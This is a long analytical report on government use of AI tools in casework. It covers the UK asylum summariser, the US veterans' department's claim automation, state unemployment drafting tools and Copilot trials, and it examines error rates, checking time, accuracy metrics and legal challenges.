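The two rates may not measure the same thing. The Home Office has not published the form that its experts used to mark the summaries, and a stricter form would lead to more failures among equally good summaries. A failed summary also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. Still, a much smaller share of summaries is now checked. If 22% of all live summaries would fail, a batch of 1,000 would contain about 220 bad ones. The specialists in the pilot would have read all 1,000, while a 0.3% check covers three and on average finds fewer than one of the 220.

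### Caseworkers as the main check

With so few expert reviews, the caseworker is usually the only person who can catch an error before it affects a decision. In the "interview-decide" model, the official who interviews the claimant also decides the claim, and so may remember a detail that the summary omits. In Tuckett's survey of caseworkers, 73% said their unit always or often worked this way. An official who takes over a colleague's case has only the transcript to compare with the summary.

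Many caseworkers have had little time to learn the job. Tuckett reports that 882 left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months. In 2023 the Home Office quickly recruited more than 800 caseworkers without testing them for required skills such as analysing evidence. In the inspectors' survey, 44% said they had received no mentoring. Staff this inexperienced are less likely to notice what a summary leaves out.

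The rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence also conflicts with the department's productivity targets. The Home Office raised these in July 2025, when none of the main asylum offices was meeting its quality target. Only about a quarter of those surveyed said they regularly achieved their own targets, and 84% believed that senior managers put quantity first. Under this pressure, a caseworker might use a 23-minute saving to work on another case instead of reading more carefully. Tuckett's inspectors collected their evidence before the summariser went live, so they could not observe whether this happens.

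Senior caseworkers are supposed to assess technical specialists' work every two months, but in several offices they did not. In the year to October 2025, only 38% of these assessments of decisions had a satisfactory result. The Home Office could go back to having specialists review every summary, as they did in the pilot, but it would first need to know how well they find errors.

Feedback from later stages is limited too. The Home Office routinely samples only 2% of decisions, down from an earlier target of 3.5%. Since it changed its casework system, it has also been unable to send data on appeal outcomes back to the offices that made the decisions, a fault it expected to fix by the end of 2025. Until it does, an office cannot easily tell whether judges keep overturning its refusals because caseworkers overlooked the same kind of fact. Summaries also can't restore facts missing from the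 transcript. Inspectors found cases in which officials asked claimants to keep their answers short and did not explore important points.

A check on the official summariser would not detect a summary that a caseworker had made with an unapproved program. The Home Office does not permit Microsoft's Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, but inspectors found evidence that staff had used it and ChatGPT inappropriately in both. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. In the summer of 2025, 95 of the 252 caseworkers who answered the survey's question about AI had used the policy search and 38 had used other AI tools.

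### The legal opinion and the department's defence

In their opinion of March 2026, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson conclude that aspects of the tools' use are likely to be unlawful. They are most definite about secrecy. They argue that fairness at common law gives claimants a right to know that AI is being used on their claim and how, and to see the summaries. The Home Office does not tell claimants that it is using AI. A claimant who could read the summary, or have it translated, could spot an omission without reading 50 pages, because she knows what she said in the interview.

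Their other main arguments depend on what happens in practice. A caseworker who relies on a summary and therefore misses a relevant fact may have decided the claim unlawfully, because the law requires caseworkers to consider all the important evidence. A decision based on a significant error in a summary may also be unlawful. The barristers cite the Tameside duty, under which a public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides. They think the department risks breaching this duty if it doesn't assess the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, possible bias and the alternatives. They also argue that inaccurate summaries without adequate safeguards could make the UK's assessment of a claimant's risk of torture less rigorous than human rights law requires.

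*Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, a report by the immigration law information service EIN, notes that the opinion could help claimants challenge decisions. However, a campaign group commissioned the opinion, which relies on public documents and is not a court ruling. Claimants who don't know whether a caseworker used the tool will also find it difficult to bring a challenge.

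Ministers say in defence of the tools that they cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers read everything. This responds directly to one of the barristers' points, that they had found no clear guidance requiring staff to consider the original material in full. If caseworkers follow the rule, a faulty summary does limited damage, and the department can argue that the transcript, which claimants can correct, remains the evidence. The barristers also asked for technical measures and audits to confirm that staff consider the original material. Norris's general quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered the documents, but a reviewer who sees only the finished decision may not be able to tell how carefully they read them.

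The government's AI Playbook for departments calls for meaningful human control. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office confirmed in April 2026 that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, citing the timing of the pilots. The pilots took place before the Playbook appeared in February 2025, but both full rollouts came after.

The department says it has completed equality assessments of both tools and that they show compliance with its legal duties. In 2025, however, it refused a freedom of information request for the summariser's assessment, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. The minister Mike Tapp said in April 2026 that the department was updating the assessments and intended to publish them once the summariser was live, according to Parallel Parliament. He would not commit to publishing the data protection assessments. Illingworth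 wrote in late October that the equality assessments were still unpublished.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. In its latest response, reported by the Guardian and cited in UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the department repeats that trained specialists decide asylum claims. It also says that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results. Those results could settle much of the dispute about accuracy if they include the marking form and the failure rate before anyone corrects a summary. To show whether caseworkers read the transcripts, the department would also have to collect evidence from live cases.

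## Evidence gathering and draft decisions in US benefit claims

The Home Office's summariser works on an existing transcript, but staff at VA, the US veterans' department, first have to collect the records that could prove a claim. Paul Shute, a former director of VA's benefits automation, told The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, that about 86% of the time a claim was pending went to collecting and making sense of the evidence and then sending out a decision. Making the decision itself was one of the quickest steps. VA's main AI tool for this stage is Automated Decision Support (ADS), part of a $485 million contract with IBM.

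### What the claims processor sees on screen

Veterans with an illness or injury from military service can receive a monthly payment. VA's caseworkers, called claims processors, have to determine whether the veteran has the condition, whether service caused or worsened it, and how severe it is. VA presumes the link to service for some conditions if the veteran was in a certain place at a certain time. The 2022 PACT Act extended benefits to many veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards. ADS started with presumptive conditions linked to that law and now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes.

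The ADS tool searches the veteran's file and federal records for key evidence and compiles a summary sheet. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, described the result at a House hearing in spring 2026, covered in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. For a Navy veteran, ADS looks up the dates of service and whether the veteran was within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. The claims processor then sees screens that mark each condition the tool treats as proven as "satisfied".

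ADS uses machine learning to retrieve the information, according to VA's inventory of AI tools, and the conditions that Devlin listed are fixed rules about distances and dates. Such rules are easy to check, but their results depend on what records the software found and whether it read them correctly. If the software misreads a date, the rule will produce a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty.

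A claims processor who doubts a "satisfied" mark can open the record behind it. A missing mark is harder to interpret, because the veteran may not meet the condition or the tool may have overlooked the evidence. Sandra Flint, another VA official, told the hearing that staff can look for anything that seems to be missing. Devlin also stressed that ADS will not deny a claim. But a processor who assumes that a missing mark means the evidence doesn't exist will deny the claim, and the denial will count as a human decision. Veterans may appeal wrongful denials, but few people complain about payments they should not have received, so VA learns little from appeals about conditions that the tool wrongly marked as satisfied.

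The processor still has to weigh conflicting medical opinions, judge how severe the disability is and set the date from which VA owes payment. VA also considered a tool, Smart Ratings Recommendation, that would have proposed a disability rating for the processor to approve, but VA told The War Horse that it had paused the project indefinitely.

The War Horse reports that in 2023 VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found that ADS had failed to recognise duplicate evidence, identified false evidence and missed relevant information, which led to inaccurate decisions. VA changed the system, and the inspector general accepted the changes in December 2025. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, called ADS "really hit or miss". He said it let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed or correct an error. This is one former employee's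 recollection and does not cover later versions. VA updates ADS every six to eight weeks, so staff may need to relearn where it tends to fail.

VA staff do overrule software. The program they use to write decisions has rules-based tools that display a warning when a step looks wrong. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) counts 50,800 overrides of such warnings in six months of 2024. An override is correct if the warning doesn't fit the evidence or current policy. The total shows that processors are allowed to overrule the program and do so, but not whether their overrides are correct.

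### Why claims are moving faster

Devlin told the House committee that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81. Keller reports in *VA says it processed a record 3.11 million disability compensation claims* that the average had fallen further, to 69.2 days, in October 2026.

ADS probably contributed, but several other things changed in the same period. Military Times' *VA claims backlog drops below 70,000 for first time in six years* (2026) reports that VA added 9,000 claims adjudicators between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024. Many of them would have become fully productive only later. VA also brought back mandatory overtime in May 2025 and, according to The War Horse, raised it from 20 to 25 hours a month. MeriTalk reported that Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued that VA had predicted both the surge in claims and the later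 decline in 2022.

VA could estimate how much ADS itself affected waiting times, because it extended the tool to one group of conditions after another. It could compare waiting times for each group before and after it joined, using conditions that had not yet joined as a control. This would remove much of the effect of hiring and overtime, which the fall in the overall average does not separate from the tool's effect. Evidence gathering also remains the bottleneck. In July 2026, about 80% of VA's 600,000 pending claims were at that stage, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*.

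### Why VA is both 94% and 83% accurate

At the same House hearing, Devlin said that VA's accuracy was over 94%, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that this was accuracy by issue, and that only 83.31% of claims were accurate. Both figures were correct, but the first counts issues and the second counts claims.

One claim can cover several medical conditions, and VA decides each as a separate issue. If a veteran claims for tinnitus, a knee injury and a back injury, and VA decides the first two correctly but wrongly refuses the third, its accuracy is two out of three when measured by issue but zero when measured by claim.

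The size of the gap depends on how the errors are spread. In an invented example, VA decides 100 claims with three issues each and gets 18 of the 300 issues wrong:

| Where the 18 errors fall | Claims with an error | Accuracy by issue | Accuracy by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each in 18 claims | 18 | 94% | 82% |
| Two each in 9 claims | 9 | 94% | 91% |
| Three each in 6 claims | 6 | 94% | 94% |

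If errors fell at random, with each issue having a 94% chance of being right, the share of fully correct claims with $n$ issues would be

$$0.94^n$$

For three issues this gives 83.1%, almost exactly VA's figure. That doesn't prove that the average claim has three issues, because real errors probably cluster in difficult files. But the formula suggests that veterans with many issues bear most of the risk. A veteran with ten issues would have only a 54% chance of a decision without any error.

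Flint defended the change to counting by issue. She said it gives more detail about what goes wrong, whereas under the older measure "if you get one wrong, the whole thing is wrong". That detail helps with training staff, since a manager needs to know that the errors are mostly in, say, back injuries. But the claim-based figure is closer to what matters to a veteran waiting for the correct payment. VA also misses its own issue-based target of 98%.

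Whether accuracy has risen or fallen depends on the starting year. Issue-based accuracy was close to 97% before the spring of 2022, fell to 90% near the end of the Biden administration, and then recovered to 93.88%, according to VA in October 2026. VA's critics compare the present with 2022, while VA compares it with 2024. Some people The War Horse interviewed blame the earlier fall on the thousands of new employees, who needed time to learn the work. Figures from a single month can also mislead. In March 2026, Rep. Cohen's office (2026) wrote to VA that claim-based accuracy was trending down and stood at 81.73%, but within weeks it was back above 83%.

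All of these rates cover the whole caseload, so they can't show whether claims that went through ADS have more errors than others. They also depend on what VA's reviewers count as an error. A specialist checks three to five randomly chosen claims from each decision-maker every month. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits for VA's inspector general, told NOTUS in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* that VA uses a limited checklist. Her auditors look for any conflict with policy or law and find a higher error rate. If she is right, both 94% and 83% are too high.

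VA denied 35% of claims in fiscal 2024, 38% in fiscal 2025 and 39% in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to internal data that NOTUS also obtained. VA told Military Times that its approval rate of 60% was in line with the past ten years. One would expect a small rise in denials if staff had begun to treat missing marks in ADS as missing evidence, but a higher share of weak claims or pressure to finish quickly would have the same effect. To find the cause, a reviewer would need to reopen a sample of denied claims and search the full file for each.

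### How many claims processors are left

VA said in October 2026 that it had more than 13,000 employees to process claims. Keller reports in *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors* that it planned to hire over 2,000 more in fiscal 2027. But Richardson (2026), in *VA hiring over 2,000 employees across the country to process claims*, describes the hiring as a plan for "the coming years", so the new staff may not all arrive that year.

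Estimates differ on how many claims processors VA has lost since January 2025. Government Executive (2026) reported that VA shed nearly 2,000 in fiscal 2025. NOTUS puts the loss under the Trump administration at 2,400 and reports that VA's benefits administration as a whole has lost 5,000 employees, or 15% of its workforce. Representative Nikki Budzinski said at a July 2026 hearing that VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025.

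If these losses and the 13,000 refer to the same jobs, VA had between 15,400 and 15,700 claims processors in January 2025 and has since lost about one in six. The planned hires would replace most, but not all, of the lost processors. These figures are rough because the sources clearly don't count the same jobs. For example, estimates of how many processors VA added under Biden range from 7,300 to more than 10,000. The headcounts also don't separate out the specialists who review other people's decisions, and losing reviewers would directly weaken VA's ability to measure errors.

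VA processed a record 3.11 million claims in fiscal 2026, about 240 for each of its present claims staff. Employees told NOTUS that they must spend 80% of their working hours on cases, and that time in training or lost to computer failures no longer reduces what managers expect of them. Those who miss a target can face dismissal. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, said that some staff have an incentive to approve whatever the AI has marked as good. This is an inference, since he sees the finished decisions rather than the work itself. But the incentive is plausible, because a processor who searches for evidence that ADS missed and finds none will finish fewer cases.

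Many current processors joined between 2022 and 2024, when VA was introducing ADS, so some may have little experience assembling a file without it.

### Death claims that no caseworker decides

VA now makes some decisions without a caseworker. If a veteran dies of a condition connected to military service, the surviving spouse, children or parents can receive a monthly payment. Since 2020, software has handled many claims for this payment from start to finish. It extracts data from scanned documents such as the death certificate and applies fixed rules. If the rules allow a grant, the system writes the decision and the letter and authorises the payment. It sends all other claims to staff, so it never denies a claim itself.

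The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covered about 8,100 grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The reviewers randomly sampled 160 of them. They drew half the sample from claims where high blood pressure was a cause of death, because early tests had suggested that such claims carried a higher risk of error.

| Fault | Decisions affected, out of 160 |
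|---|---|
| The decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 |
| The decision lacked the full written explanation then required | 159 |
| The letter left out findings in the claimant's favour | 145 |
| An internal summary sheet listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 |
| VA paid the wrong amount or the wrong person | 9 |

Nearly all the decisions were faulty, but the available evidence supported most of the grants, so the effect on families' income was smaller than the fault rate suggests. Some of the faults are trivial, such as the order of items on the summary sheet. VA also abolished the requirement for a full written explanation in March 2025, after the inspector general pointed out the problem. The omission of favourable findings matters more, because those findings bind later decision-makers. If VA accepts that a veteran's service qualified, for example, the family should not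 have to prove it again, but a survivor who doesn't know about the finding can't easily hold VA to it.

The nine payment errors are the most serious. In some cases the system paid although the cause of death had no link to service, and in others it did not verify that the claimant was eligible. Task & Purpose, a military news site, describes a family's claim over a death from heart disease, for which the system wrongly approved $22,692 in payments within two days. The inspector general states that at least 190 decisions, or 2%, had payment errors, worth at least $2.7 million. These figures are deliberately taken from the low end of the statistical range. The central estimate is 418 decisions, about 5%, and $6.7 million, with a wide margin of error because it is based on only nine cases.

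VA did its own quality reviews of these decisions but used a shorter checklist for automated claims than for manual ones. The shorter checklist covered whether the system had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the benefit, but not the list of evidence or the favourable findings. The evidence list was faulty in all 160 sampled decisions, so a reviewer asked to check it could have found the problem in the first letter. A VA analyst had reported the problem in April 2020. VA closed the report the same month without changing the system, on the grounds that the decision and the letter together listed enough evidence.

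VA accepted the recommendation to revise the checklist but said that it would never match the one for manual claims, which is used to find differences between individual employees. Software that follows fixed rules has no such differences. This is a reasonable argument for checking fewer automated decisions, since one defect will recur in every claim to which the rule applies, but not for checking fewer features of each decision. VA agreed only in part with the wider findings. It maintained that the decisions comply with all legal requirements and questioned how the inspector general had concluded that high blood pressure claims were more prone to error. The inspector general replied that the report contains no such conclusion. VA planned to add the missing details to its letters by October 31, 2026, after moving to a new platform.

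The PACT Act had required VA to explain to Congress how its modernisation plans would reflect certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA's plan did not mention that software was already granting death claims with no human involved. VA's lawyers had advised in 2022 that the principles were aspirational and did not rule out automatic payments to survivors. In July 2026, Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told Congress that "Every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee". This can be true because a survivor's claim is not a disability claim, but a listener could easily have thought he meant VA benefits in general.

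### Generative tools and the problem of opacity

VA plans to use generative AI for document intake, classification and what it calls preliminary adjudication. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned Congress about such uses in July 2026. His testimony, *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), describes generative systems as still largely "black boxes", whose designers may not fully understand how they produce their outputs. This could make it harder for users and VA to detect errors. It could also complicate appeals, because it may be unclear who is accountable for a decision.

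A claims processor with the medical record and enough time can check whether a drafted sentence about a knee injury is true without knowing how the model works. The model's opacity matters more once somebody has found an error and wants to know how many other claims it affects. In the death-claims system, an engineer can read the faulty rule and list every decision that used it. A generative model might leave a favourable finding out of one letter and include it in the next, and nobody could find the reason by reading its code. VA would then have to search the letters, or a large sample of them.

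Thomas's testimony summarises earlier GAO work and VA documents, and contains no test of ADS or of any generative tool. Its most concrete evidence is about staff training. GAO made ten recommendations in 2021 on training claims processors, and by July 2026 VA had carried out eight. VA had still not shown that it was acting on its plans to evaluate the training. Without that evaluation, it can't be sure that its staff know the rules well enough to correct a draft.

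AI could also produce some of the evidence that processors check draft decisions against. Representative Jack Bergman said in April 2026 that VA had since August 2025 been testing an AI program that fills in disability questionnaires from medical records, which reduces the need for a doctor's examination. VA listed a similar program as not yet deployed. A processor who compared a draft decision with such a questionnaire would be checking one AI output against another, and the medical records behind both can run to thousands of pages.

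### Policy search and draft decisions in unemployment offices

Some state unemployment agencies have turned to generative AI sooner. Ohio, New Hampshire and Nevada are among the states that have adopted it to search policy or draft decisions, and Nevada uses it to draft appeal decisions. Colorado tested it for drafting questions to claimants and employers.

An adjudicator who uses a policy search has to open the passage the answer is based on and confirm that it is still in force and comes from the right state, since states have their own rules on when quitting a job is justified. These checks won't reveal an exception that the answer leaves out, such as a provision on unsafe work in the warehouse worker's case.

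A draft decision needs more checking, because it combines findings of fact with a reading of the law. On appeal, the official who held the hearing may remember testimony that the draft omits, as an asylum caseworker who conducted the interview might. But the claimant and the employer often contradict each other, and an official who reads a fluent draft that accepts the employer's version may adopt it without consciously deciding whom to believe. To guard against this, the official can write down the disputed facts and a finding on each before opening the draft. This uses up some of the time the draft saves, but takes far less time than writing the whole decision by hand.

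Agencies can easily measure drafting time, but a shorter time may mean a better tool or a more superficial check. Planting known errors in some drafts to see whether staff catch them would be a better test, as it would be for the asylum summaries. The rate at which higher appeal bodies overturn decisions is a weaker measure, because many claimants who lose do not appeal again.

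## Time saved and time spent checking

A tool that halves the time needed to draft a decision can still leave an agency with more work, because somebody has to check the draft and correct its errors. The net saving on one case is

$$S = T_0 - T_1 - C - eK$$

Here $T_0$ is the handling time without the tool, $T_1$ is the handling time with it, and $C$ is the time staff spend checking the output. The error rate is $e$, and $K$ is the average time it takes to correct an error, whether a colleague finds it the same day or a judge finds it on appeal. Caseworkers also make errors without the tool, so $e$ should cover only the errors that the tool adds. If the tool prevents more errors than it adds, $e$ is negative and the saving grows. If a caseworker checks the output while working, that time is already in $T_1$ and should not be counted again in $C$.

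### The asylum pilot with checking included

The Home Office's pilot of its asylum summariser supplies every term except $C$. Reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. In the 9% of cases where specialists withdrew the summary, caseworkers lost the 23 minutes, which comes to about 2 minutes per case when spread over all cases:

$$S = 72 - 49 - C - 0.09 \times 23 \approx 21 - C$$

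Each minute that the specialists spent on review, a figure the Home Office does not give, takes a minute off the saving.

| Specialist's review time per summary | Net saving per case | Share of the original 72 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 21 minutes | 29% |
| 5 minutes | 16 minutes | 22% |
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 15% |
| 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 20 minutes | 1 minute | 1% |
| 30 minutes | Loss of 9 minutes | -13% |
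| 72 minutes | Loss of 51 minutes | -71% |

The saving disappears if checking a summary takes 21 minutes, or about 25 seconds a page for a 50-page transcript. A specialist who only looked up the sentences in the summary might have taken less time than that. If specialists read the whole transcript to look for omissions, and took as long as an unaided caseworker, the pilot used 51 more minutes of staff time per case than the old method. Any time they spent on summaries also left them less time to review interviews and decisions.

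In live use, experts check so few summaries that the specialists' part of $C$ is close to zero, so the calculated saving rises. But faulty summaries now reach caseworkers. At the 22% failure rate that Illingworth reported, the 23-minute saving is lost if faulty summaries take an average of 104 minutes each to put right, including the many that may do no harm. One overturned refusal could easily take longer than that. The Home Office has published no estimate of how many faulty summaries lead to an overturned refusal, and its figures leave out the time of judges and lawyers, who would do much of the extra work.

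One of the six questions the department listed for its evaluation was whether the tools save money. It left that question open, saying it needed a larger sample and the costs of full deployment to answer it.

### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues tested their tool that suggests topics and drafts questions for unemployment claims, and they timed the whole task, including the editing. The claims data could not leave the state's secure computer system, so they could not use the leading commercial models and instead adapted two copies of a small open model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They trained the copy that drafts questions on 46,000 examples from past claims, all handled by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

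Eight working adjudicators then wrote questions for 200 past claims in which the worker had quit, none of which they had handled before. The researchers randomly assigned each adjudicator to start with or without the tool and switched them every week. Four people worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. This design compares adjudicators with themselves as well as with each other, which matters because some write much better questions than others. The study produced 788 questionnaires instead of 800 because one adjudicator was promoted and did not finish.

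Six quality assurance staff and senior managers judged quality by comparing pairs of questionnaires for the same claim and choosing the better one to send, without knowing who or what had written them. The pairs included questionnaires from the two randomised groups (adjudicators with the tool and adjudicators without it), unedited drafts by the model, and the questionnaires the agency had originally sent.

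The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per questionnaire. If it had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 80% of the time (p = 0.8). Adjudicators finished slightly more of the easy claims very quickly, but on complex claims they spent as much time editing the draft as they had saved by not writing it. They submitted only 22% of the drafts unchanged. Questionnaires written with the tool were also longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. The extra questions may prevent another round of letters, or they may only give the claimant more to answer. The researchers did not measure the number of rounds, the time to a decision or the rate of appeals.

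The reviewers' preferences were as follows:

| Questionnaires compared | Preference | Comparisons | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool, against unaided | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Model alone, against the original | 54% model, 31% original, 14% equal | 90 | 0.1 |
| Unaided, against the original | 56% unaided, 26% original | 105 | 0.001 |
| With the tool, against model alone | Strongly for the adjudicators with the tool | 202 | below 0.001 |

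All eight adjudicators rated the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved them time. Their answers about time were closer to the measured result than their general enthusiasm was, which suggests that asking staff whether they want to keep a tool is a poor substitute for timing their work.

### Why the baseline changes the answer

In Colorado's pilot, reviewers preferred questions written by adjudicators without the tool to those in old records by 56% to 26%, so taking part in the trial was enough to improve the questions. Reviewers also preferred the model's drafts to the old records, by 54% to 31%, and the tool's users were happy. A simpler pilot that only asked staff for their opinions and compared the model's drafts with old records would have produced only the last two results, and both would have supported a purchase. The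 comparison between the model and the records was also the weakest statistically, with only 90 pairs.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The participants, whom managers had helped to select, may have been better than the average adjudicator. They worked without a backlog and saw the relevant details of each claim on one screen. They may also have taken more care because they knew that researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The trial can't separate these causes. If the single screen or the lighter workload improved the questions, an agency could get the same improvement without a language model.

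The old records may still be the fairer baseline for some offices. In a recession, claims pile up and agencies hire people who have never written a follow-up question. Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to improve quality under those conditions but did not test anyone under that pressure. They also write that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, which is hard to reconcile with their reviewers' preference for unaided adjudicators over the model alone.

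The most hopeful result concerns two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated their questionnaires well below their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap closed when they used it. An agency that wants more consistent decisions might value this more than speed. However, the result comes from only two people, and the researchers grouped them by their answers to a survey taken after they used the tool, not by their experience. A trial that recruited new staff from the start could confirm the result.

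The tool has since won a national award for AI pilots. In Arnold Ventures' *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, one of the trial's funders praises the team for measuring whether it worked and publishing the results, but also says the tool "speeds up unemployment decisions". The trial timed only the drafting of questions, and showed no measurable gain in speed there.

### General office assistants in the UK and Australia

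Governments have also published time savings from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant built into office programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the largest UK trial, which gave licences to 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies for the last three months of 2024. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day by their own estimate. They chose from a list of ranges. The analysts used the middle of each range but counted the top one, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes, which may understate the savings of the heaviest users.

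However, the sample probably pushes the average up. About 36% of licence holders (7,115 people) answered the survey. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. There was no comparison group, and the survey topics did not include time spent checking. The Government Digital Service could not establish what users did with the time they saved. A ministerial statement nonetheless called the methodology "robust" (UK Parliament, 2025).

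The Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), came closer to a full calculation of the time saved. It asked 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week and analysed 300 of the diaries. For each task, users recorded how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. If they had thrown the output away, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as a loss. This adjustment cut the average saving on summarising research from 1.6 hours to 0.8, and on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. Image generation went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The method counts all new tasks as losses, though some were presumably worth doing, but it does include the time spent on output that users threw away.

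The diaries are weakest on checking. Users said only whether they had spent more, less or about the same time on quality assurance as they would have without Copilot. They reported less time for 51% of emails and more time for 30% of slide presentations. They didn't say how much more, so the extra time cannot be subtracted from the 0.8 hours saved. Less checking is also ambiguous, because users may check less when a draft is good or when they trust it too much.

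To test the diaries, researchers watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and another analyst scored the results without knowing which were which. Those with Copilot summarised two reports in under 13 minutes, against nearly 42 minutes for the others, and their summaries were more accurate. Copilot users made slides almost 8 minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 5 for those without it. Correcting those slides would probably have used up the 8 minutes. In Excel, the Copilot users were slower and less accurate. The department warns that the groups were very small, with two or three people on each side of a task. Overall it found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on that question.

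The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a large comparison group, which the cross-government trial lacked. It surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without about how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks. Its headline estimate is a saving of 19 minutes a day. Licences went to volunteers and people whom colleagues had nominated, nobody recorded how long tasks took before the trial, and all the times are self-reported.

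The estimated saving also depends on whether the analysts adjust for interest in AI. It is 10 minutes with no adjustment for differences between the groups, 11 or 12 after adjusting for factors such as grade, age and type of job, and 19 after also adjusting for interest in AI. The analysts added this last adjustment because AI enthusiasts may spend longer on some tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving. But the department measured interest near the end of the trial, when months of using Copilot might already have changed it, and adjusting for something the tool has changed can distort the result.

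The 19 minutes also seem to be an average per task, because the separate savings for the eight tasks average 19. Those savings add up to 155 minutes a day, but when the department asked users directly, only 30% said Copilot saved them more than an hour. One possible reason is that the tasks overlap, since writing an email often involves searching for information. Another is that people may be poor at estimating how they spend their day.

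The survey had no separate question about checking time, but some users said in interviews that verifying the output had cancelled out the time saved. One said, "if I had done it manually from the beginning, it would have been better".

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) assesses a similar trial across the Australian government. It reports that users perceived a 50 to 70% cut in the time needed to summarise information and prepare first drafts. These figures rely on users' own sense of how long the tasks would otherwise take, not on a comparison with colleagues working without Copilot, and they don't show how much of the remaining time went on checking. The tax office reported its largest saving, nearly an hour, on data visualisation. The Home Affairs department was more cautious, saying that Copilot may save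 time on tasks such as taking minutes.

| Trial | Published saving | Who estimated the time | Comparison group | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 4 seconds per questionnaire | Measured by software | Yes, random | Included |
| Home Office, asylum summaries | 23 minutes per case | Staff | Yes, small | Specialists' review left out |
| Government Digital Service | 26 minutes a day | Staff | No | Not measured |
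| Department for Business and Trade, diaries | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 lost per task | Staff | No | Only "more", "less" or "the same" |
| Department for Business and Trade, observed tasks | From 29 minutes saved to 4 lost per task | Researchers | Yes, very small | Accuracy scored, correction not timed |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 19 minutes a day | Staff | Yes, not random | Not measured separately |
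| Digital Transformation Agency | 50 to 70% on two tasks | Staff | None for this figure | Not separated |

The trials covered different tasks and questions, so their figures cannot be ranked against each other. The Colorado trial, the only one in the table that combined random assignment with measured times, had the smallest saving. This does not prove that the other savings would disappear under the same test, because the Colorado tool did a narrower job with a weaker model than many office assistants use.

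The Copilot results are also a poor guide to casework. DWP gave no licences to frontline staff such as those in jobcentres. The cross-government trial included some caseworkers, but they used the same general assistant as everyone else. Office workers often summarise meetings they attended or documents they know, so they can check the result largely from memory. DWP's interviewees said their confidence came from knowing the material. A caseworker who takes over a stranger's file can't check a summary of it from memory. An agency that cut posts because of these time savings would be assuming that checking a claimant's file takes no longer than checking the notes of one's own meeting.

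### Will savings grow with practice and better models?

Supporters of these tools argue that short trials underestimate their benefits. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, says that it can take up to 11 weeks to start building the habit of using AI. The cross-government trial lasted three months, but some users received their licences only at the end of the first month, and Christmas disrupted the last month. Microsoft also points out that nine of the 12 organisations kept their licences. The Government Digital Service found that people who were more familiar with AI reported saving more time, and users said the gains could rise as they learned to write better instructions.

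That link could run in either direction, since people who find a tool useful tend to use it more and become familiar with it. Use of Copilot in Outlook fell from its peak by the end of the trial, although the holidays may explain this. Users in each of the three UK evaluations reported their time savings only once, so the results can't show a trend.

The argument about better models is stronger. Magesh and colleagues used a small 2024 model that is now far behind newer ones, and adjudicators lost time on complex claims because they had to edit its drafts. Drafts from a model that picked out the important details would need less editing. The researchers also think adjudicators may spend less time editing as the system learns from their corrections and as they come to trust it.

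In the formula, a better model reduces $e$ and probably $T_1$, but it does not automatically reduce $C$. Reading a 50-page transcript to look for omissions takes the same time whether the model omits something from one summary in five or one in a hundred. Staff can check faster with practice if they learn where the tool tends to fail, but they can speed up just as much because they trust the tool and look less carefully. The measured saving would grow in both cases, so an agency that wants to claim it has to measure errors over the same period.

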